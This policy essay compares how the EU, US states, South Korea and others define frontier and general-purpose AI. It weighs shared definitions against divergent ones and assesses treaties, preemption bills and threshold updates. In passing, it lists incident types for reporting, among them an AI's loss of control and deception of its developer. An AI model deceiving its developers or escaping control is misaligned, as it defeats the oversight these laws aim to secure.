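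The existing definitions don't match well. The 42 instruments contain 52 definitions, and more than two-thirds do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what "general-purpose" means. Eighteen describe only what a model produces, such as text or images. About half clearly describe a model and four describe a system in the EU's sense, while most of the others mix the two or use a vague word such as "technology". Australia, Britain and Japan each have six definitions, so a company can face inconsistent terms within one country.

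Developers would also struggle to tell from many of these definitions whether a rule covers them. Of the seventeen jurisdictions with at least one definition, fifteen rely on a written description, a type of output or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a compute threshold.

The figure of 15 out of 20 should be interpreted carefully, because not every law needs to define general-purpose AI. Brazil's electoral court, for example, regulates people who distribute synthetic campaign material. It has to define that material, but the size of the model that produced it doesn't matter. A missing definition does more harm in a law that tries to regulate developers, but few binding laws in the sample do so outside the EU and South Korea.

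The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. Its jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the world as a whole. Its own definition is based partly on the EU AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU's definitions match it best. Counting generative AI as a form of general-purpose AI could also have skewed the results, but the main pattern held without the 12 instruments that qualified only on that basis. The study examined only texts, so it cannot show how regulators apply the same words in practice, or whether companies in countries with matching definitions spend less on compliance.

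### The case for regulatory diversity

Governments that share a definition also share its mistakes. Suppose five regulators each write their own definition, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. Sharing one definition raises that chance to 1 in 5, but it also raises the chance that all five cover the model from 33 per cent to 80 per cent. In practice, regulators read one another's drafts, so their mistakes are never fully independent, but when definitions differ, one regulator that notices a danger can still warn the others.

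The American laws already share some mistakes. Maldonado criticises legislators for repeating the threshold of 10^26 operations without a strong technical basis. New York also copied a drafting error from California, whose definition of a *model* closely follows the OECD's definition of a *system*. New York's first text defined "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" separately, using wording for "model" that resembled President Biden's 2023 executive order, but the amended act has only California's definition. Cavello and colleagues found that legislative staff often borrow definitions whole, knowing little about the assumptions behind them or the companion terms that limited their scope in the original law.

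The second objection is that governments may agree only on the weakest version. New York's concessions are good evidence for this. But later events suggest that a common text need not stop states from going further. Illinois used the same thresholds and added independent audits. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, told City & State that New York had shown California's law was "not the ceiling".

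In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the State Senate, introduced a bill that would require the new office to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate would also require the office to review those standards every year. The bill builds on the amended act and does not need a new definition of a frontier model. It shows that stronger duties can be added to shared definitions, but it was still in committee that month, so it does not show that legislators will pass them.

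A third argument for letting laws differ is that they serve as experiments. If every government had the same rule, nobody would find out whether another worked better. The American judge Louis Brandeis made this argument famous in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country.

The value of experimentation is a strong reason for states to impose different duties but a weak reason for them to use different definitions, because results can be compared only if they are measured the same way. From January 2027, California and New York will receive reports of the same kinds of incident on different deadlines. Officials could compare the two reports on one event and see whether a 72-hour deadline produces useful early warnings or mostly guesswork. If the states also defined incidents differently, officials could not tell whether the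 deadline or the definition had caused the result.

Frontier laws also make poor experiments because the same few companies are subject to all of them. A company that improves its security because of an Illinois audit will be safer in California too. Rules on how AI is used are easier to compare, since an employer in Colorado and one in a state without such a law can follow different hiring practices.

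### Which terms to share

Countries gain most from sharing definitions of terms that describe a fact, because different wording adds work without protecting anyone. Each country should usually define for itself the terms that express a judgement about acceptable risk or depend on its other laws. The table applies this test.

| Term or rule | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which operations count as training compute | Yes | One calculation can then serve every law |
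| Model, system, developer and affiliate | Yes, once someone has corrected the wording | They identify who and what a law covers |
| Compute threshold | Useful but not essential | A developer can compare one total with several thresholds |
| Types of incident and the contents of a report | Yes | Regulators can then combine and compare their records |
| Which incidents a developer must report | No | Governments differ on how much warning they want |
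| Amount of harm that counts as catastrophic | No | It is a political choice |
| Deadlines, audits, bans and penalties | No | Governments can learn from the differences |
| High-risk uses and fundamental rights | Mostly no | They depend on local employment, equality and constitutional law |

Governments can agree on how to count compute without agreeing on policy. The EU could keep its threshold of 10^25 operations and California its threshold of 10^26. If both counted the same operations, a developer with a total of 3 × 10^25 would know from one calculation that it was above the EU's threshold and below California's. It would still have to check any other conditions, such as South Korea's requirement that a system use the most advanced technology.

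A shared term also has to be easy to correct, or its mistakes will last longer than those of a local term. For instance, someone would have to update the common list of operations as developers invent new training methods.

Governments could share a broad list of incident types without making every type reportable. The list might separate theft of model weights, loss of control, failed safeguards and deception of the developer, and record whether anyone was hurt in each event. California could then require a report of stolen weights only after an injury, while New York required one for every theft. With such a list, New York could have used the same vocabulary as California and kept its duty to report dangerous events before anyone was hurt.

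## Legal means of keeping rules aligned

A shared list of what counts as compute will go out of date, and so will any threshold that depends on it. Governments that adopt the same definition will end up with different definitions again unless they can update it at about the same time. The legal means of coordinating these updates differ mainly in who controls them and how long they take.

### Powers to change a definition

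The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act, without asking legislators to reopen the AI Act. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" adopt such acts when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. It can raise or lower the threshold, and it can add benchmarks so that the test need not depend on compute alone.

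The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Either can block the act but not rewrite it, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

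The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April. Sixteen months have passed since the first of these reports, enough for ten months of drafting and the longest possible objection period, so the procedure does not explain the delay. Companies plan around the threshold, which is a fair reason for caution, but other governments can't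 assume that the EU will change it just because it has the power to.

California gave its officials much less power. SB 53, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance. If a federal law or regulation defines one of these terms, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The section has no such instruction for foreign law. The EU's 10^25 threshold is in a regional statute, not an international standard, so the department may consider it but is arguably not obliged to.

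The department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. A reasonable argument for removing it is that the definition determines which companies face penalties, and elected legislators normally settle such questions. Maldonado notes that California requires only a reassessment of its definitions, while the EU has the power to amend its own, and warns that the definitions may diverge further over time.

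South Korea's government can amend the decree that contains its threshold without going back to parliament.

### Equivalence clauses

SB 53 lets a developer meet California's incident-reporting rule by following an equivalent federal one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services first adopts a regulation naming the federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer then declares that it will follow that document, and any failure to do so violates California law. If the federal rule stops qualifying, the office must revoke its regulation.

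The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports. The federal document doesn't have to require developers to report incidents to California, so the state could learn of them second-hand. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that the office could designate, but a guidance document would be enough.

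The AI Act's new equivalence clause applies only between EU laws. Under Article 2(13), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, some of the Act's requirements for high-risk products can be limited where a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary delegated acts.

The closest European precedent for recognizing foreign law as equivalent is in data protection. Under the GDPR, the Commission can declare another country's protection adequate, after which companies may send personal data there without extra safeguards. Japan received such a decision in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, which shows that equivalence can end suddenly.

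The AI Act has no similar provision for general-purpose models, so a provider can't satisfy the AI Office just by complying with SB 53. The Illinois bill would accept compliance with the EU's safety requirements, but the EU wouldn't accept compliance with Illinois's requirements in return.

### Standards, reporting forms and joint tests

Private or semi-private bodies such as ISO write technical standards, which have legal force only if a law gives it to them. The EU gives them considerable force through its presumption of compliance, but SB 53 gives them much less. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework, and a developer that used very few could still meet that requirement by describing its approach honestly.

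If several laws relied on the same standard for testing a model's hacking ability, one test report could satisfy them all. ISO and the European standards body CEN have had an agreement since 1991 that lets them develop a single text and adopt it in parallel. The main difficulty is that a new ISO standard usually takes about three years, and by then developers have replaced the models it was written for several times.

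Reporting forms are quicker to introduce. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a common questionnaire on how organisations apply the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, drawn up in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. Its topics include risk assessment, security, governance and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to respond.

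Any regulator can read the same answers, but the companies describe themselves in their own words and nobody penalises vague replies. The form also covers an organisation, whereas California's transparency report covers a model, so a developer that wanted to use one document for both would have to add details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

A network of government AI institutes develops joint testing methods. It launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its name now refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In a first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented answers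 and performance in several languages. The network's most direct contribution to a common test is the February 2026 consensus on automated evaluations that Sexton cites.

The network can't require a developer to submit a model or a government to accept a result. The effect of a shared method depends on each member's own law. The EU's AI Office could use it in a compulsory evaluation, while Britain's AI Security Institute could use it only on models that companies agree to provide. Even so, two regulators who start from the same result have less to disagree about.

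### Preemption

A federal legislature can align its states' rules by displacing state laws, as two related American proposals would do. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, and Obernolte's office describes it as developed within that larger framework.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
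|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | New substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| For how long | Three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| Left to the states | Laws on the use or deployment of models | Laws on use and deployment, generally applicable laws, protection of minors, state purchasing |
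| Whistleblower protection | Included | Not included |

The draft is broader than the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarking among the laws the draft would displace. The document described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", although the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the three laws could be preempted.

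Companies would notice less change than this suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft closely follows the states' definitions and duties, with some adjustments to the definition of a critical safety incident.

The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but harder to interpret because of the word "new". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reads it as stopping states only from passing new laws, which would leave SB 53 in force. But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. The sponsors probably intend "new" to cover any duty beyond the federal ones, regardless of when a state enacted it, but a court would have to decide. California's whistleblower protections arguably fall outside the clause's three subjects and would survive under either reading.

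The bill could give the public more on incident reporting than the state laws it would displace. The sponsors' summary counts stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents without mentioning death or injury, which the state laws require. The Hugging Face break-in might well have been reportable as a loss of control, and theft of weights would be reportable in America, as it is under the EU's Code. A federal law would therefore bring the United States closer to Europe on this point and make the rules uniform across states.

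Most critics object more to the ban on exceeding the federal standard than to the standard itself. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection to justify preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition from industry and labour groups. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal act that might not survive review, and criticises the July bill for dropping the whistleblower provisions.

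There is also a serious case for federal preemption. Sexton argues that only the federal government can guarantee one up-to-date standard across state lines, and would build it on what the states already agree about. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for using licensed private specialists and leaving the Commerce Department to intervene only when catastrophe is imminent. The case would be stronger if preemption began only once the federal rules were working. The official in charge would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If the office were late, as new offices often are, developers could temporarily face neither the full federal rules nor the state ones.

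Neither proposal is law. The FRONTIER Act had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and every unpassed bill lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the sponsors would then have to start again under new leadership. They would also need the president's signature, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

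### Treaties and proposals between governments

Congress can't preempt European law, so aligning rules across borders requires agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already has a binding convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its purpose is to oblige states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it creates no duty specific to frontier models. It applies to AI systems in the OECD's broad sense, but has no category for models, sets no compute threshold and requires no reports from developers.

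Each state can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take other appropriate measures. The convention excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A country could therefore ratify it and comply fully without passing any rule for frontier developers. The negotiators could not easily add such a rule now, because an amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it.

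Four newer initiatives are more directly about advanced AI.

| Initiative | What it would define in common | Would it bind? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact (Britain) | Principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Probably politically, not legally | Britain hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 |
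| Global AI pact (EU) | Not settled | Not settled | The EU is pursuing it through the G7, G20 and UN |
| Technology Stability Board (Canada) | Potentially, standards for national regulators | Not by itself, if it follows the financial model | A proposal with support from European campaign groups |
| US-China dialogue | Potentially, which AI incidents the two governments tell each other about | No treaty | Announced in September, with a channel for incidents |

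The G20 cannot make law, so the Manchester Compact would depend on members writing its principles into their own statutes. A common list of incident types is the most useful thing its negotiators could add.

The EU's effort is the least defined. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hopes a weakened President Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies will make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress but expected it to take time. Technology commissioner Virkkunen mainly argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and will probably happen again. That is a good reason to begin with incident reporting, where European and American definitions differ most.

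The name of Canada's proposed board recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. Every year it uses a common formula to list the world's most systemically important banks, and national regulators then apply stricter rules to those banks. A technology board could do the same for frontier developers, with a single list revised on a single date. Each country would still need a law that gave the list some effect. An open letter from the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also summarised by Uuk, asks EU leaders to back the board.

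The dialogue between the United States and China involves the two countries that host nearly all frontier developers and that every other initiative needs. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington had announced it after a summit in September. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. A channel for incidents could be useful even without common laws, as telephone lines between rival militaries have been, if both sides have some agreement on when to use it.

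### If training became ten times as efficient

Suppose that by early 2027 the EU, the three American states and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 operations. On 1 March a new method makes training ten times as efficient. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations now has the abilities, including the dangerous ones, that used to take 3 × 10^26, but it is well below the threshold. To cover the same abilities as before, the threshold would have to fall tenfold, to 10^25.

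Efficiency normally improves more gradually. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that it has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take roughly 53 months (log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings). Efficiency would grow about 1.7 times in a year (2^(12/16)), so an annual review could keep up if someone acted on it. A sudden tenfold gain is a harder test because it also shows what happens between reviews.

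The estimates below allow four months for the Commission to draft a delegated act and consult on it.

| Device | Earliest realistic effect | Would the jurisdictions stay together? |
|---|---|---|
| EU designation of a single model | Weeks to a few months | No, the others have no such power |
| EU delegated act | 7 to 10 months: October 2027 to January 2028 | Only if the others also change |
| South Korean decree | A few months | Only if the others also change |
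| California, by a bill passed in 2027 | 10 months: January 2028 | New York and Illinois would need their own acts |
| California, after the department's next annual review | 22 months: January 2029 | As above |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Whenever Congress amended it | The states would, at the old threshold |
| Equivalence clause | None, because it does not change who is covered | No |
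| New international standard | About three years | Yes, where laws refer to it |
| Joint tests by the AI institutes | Weeks to months | In their evidence, but not in their duties |
| OECD reporting form | The next round of answers | Yes, but only among volunteers |
| Treaty amendment | Years | Yes, among the countries that accept it |

California's second date is so late because the department's first report is due on 1 January 2027, two months before the event. The next report would come a year later, the legislature would pass a bill during 2028, and the new definition would take effect in January 2029. Legislators could act sooner, and could make a bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, but the review does not require them to.

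The federal bill is the least able to respond when efficiency jumps. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the official in charge could raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold would release ordinary models that had grown past it. Without the power to lower it, the official couldn't bring in dangerous models trained with less compute. The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders wouldn't help, because they apply only to frontier models, and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would not legally be one. If the bill has displaced the states' power to fill the gap, the rules would be consistent across all fifty states, but none of the states would cover that model, even if it were dangerous.

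Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because it would cover older models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations inefficiently and have not become any more dangerous. CSIS counted about fifteen of these in May 2026. The EU lets a provider contest its model's classification, but the American laws don't, so their legislatures would need to apply the lower threshold only to models trained after the change.

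The AI institutes could probably show within weeks that a small training run now produced frontier abilities, and give every government the same evidence. The EU and South Korea could then each change their thresholds within a year without new legislation, but the American states could not. The gap would be smaller if California gave its Attorney General back the power to make such changes, limited to those that the institutes' joint tests supported. A board on the Canadian model could go further by publishing a common threshold each November. Even then, the EU would normally need its own delegated act, with three to six months for objections, so the European and American thresholds would differ for at least part of every year in which the number changed.
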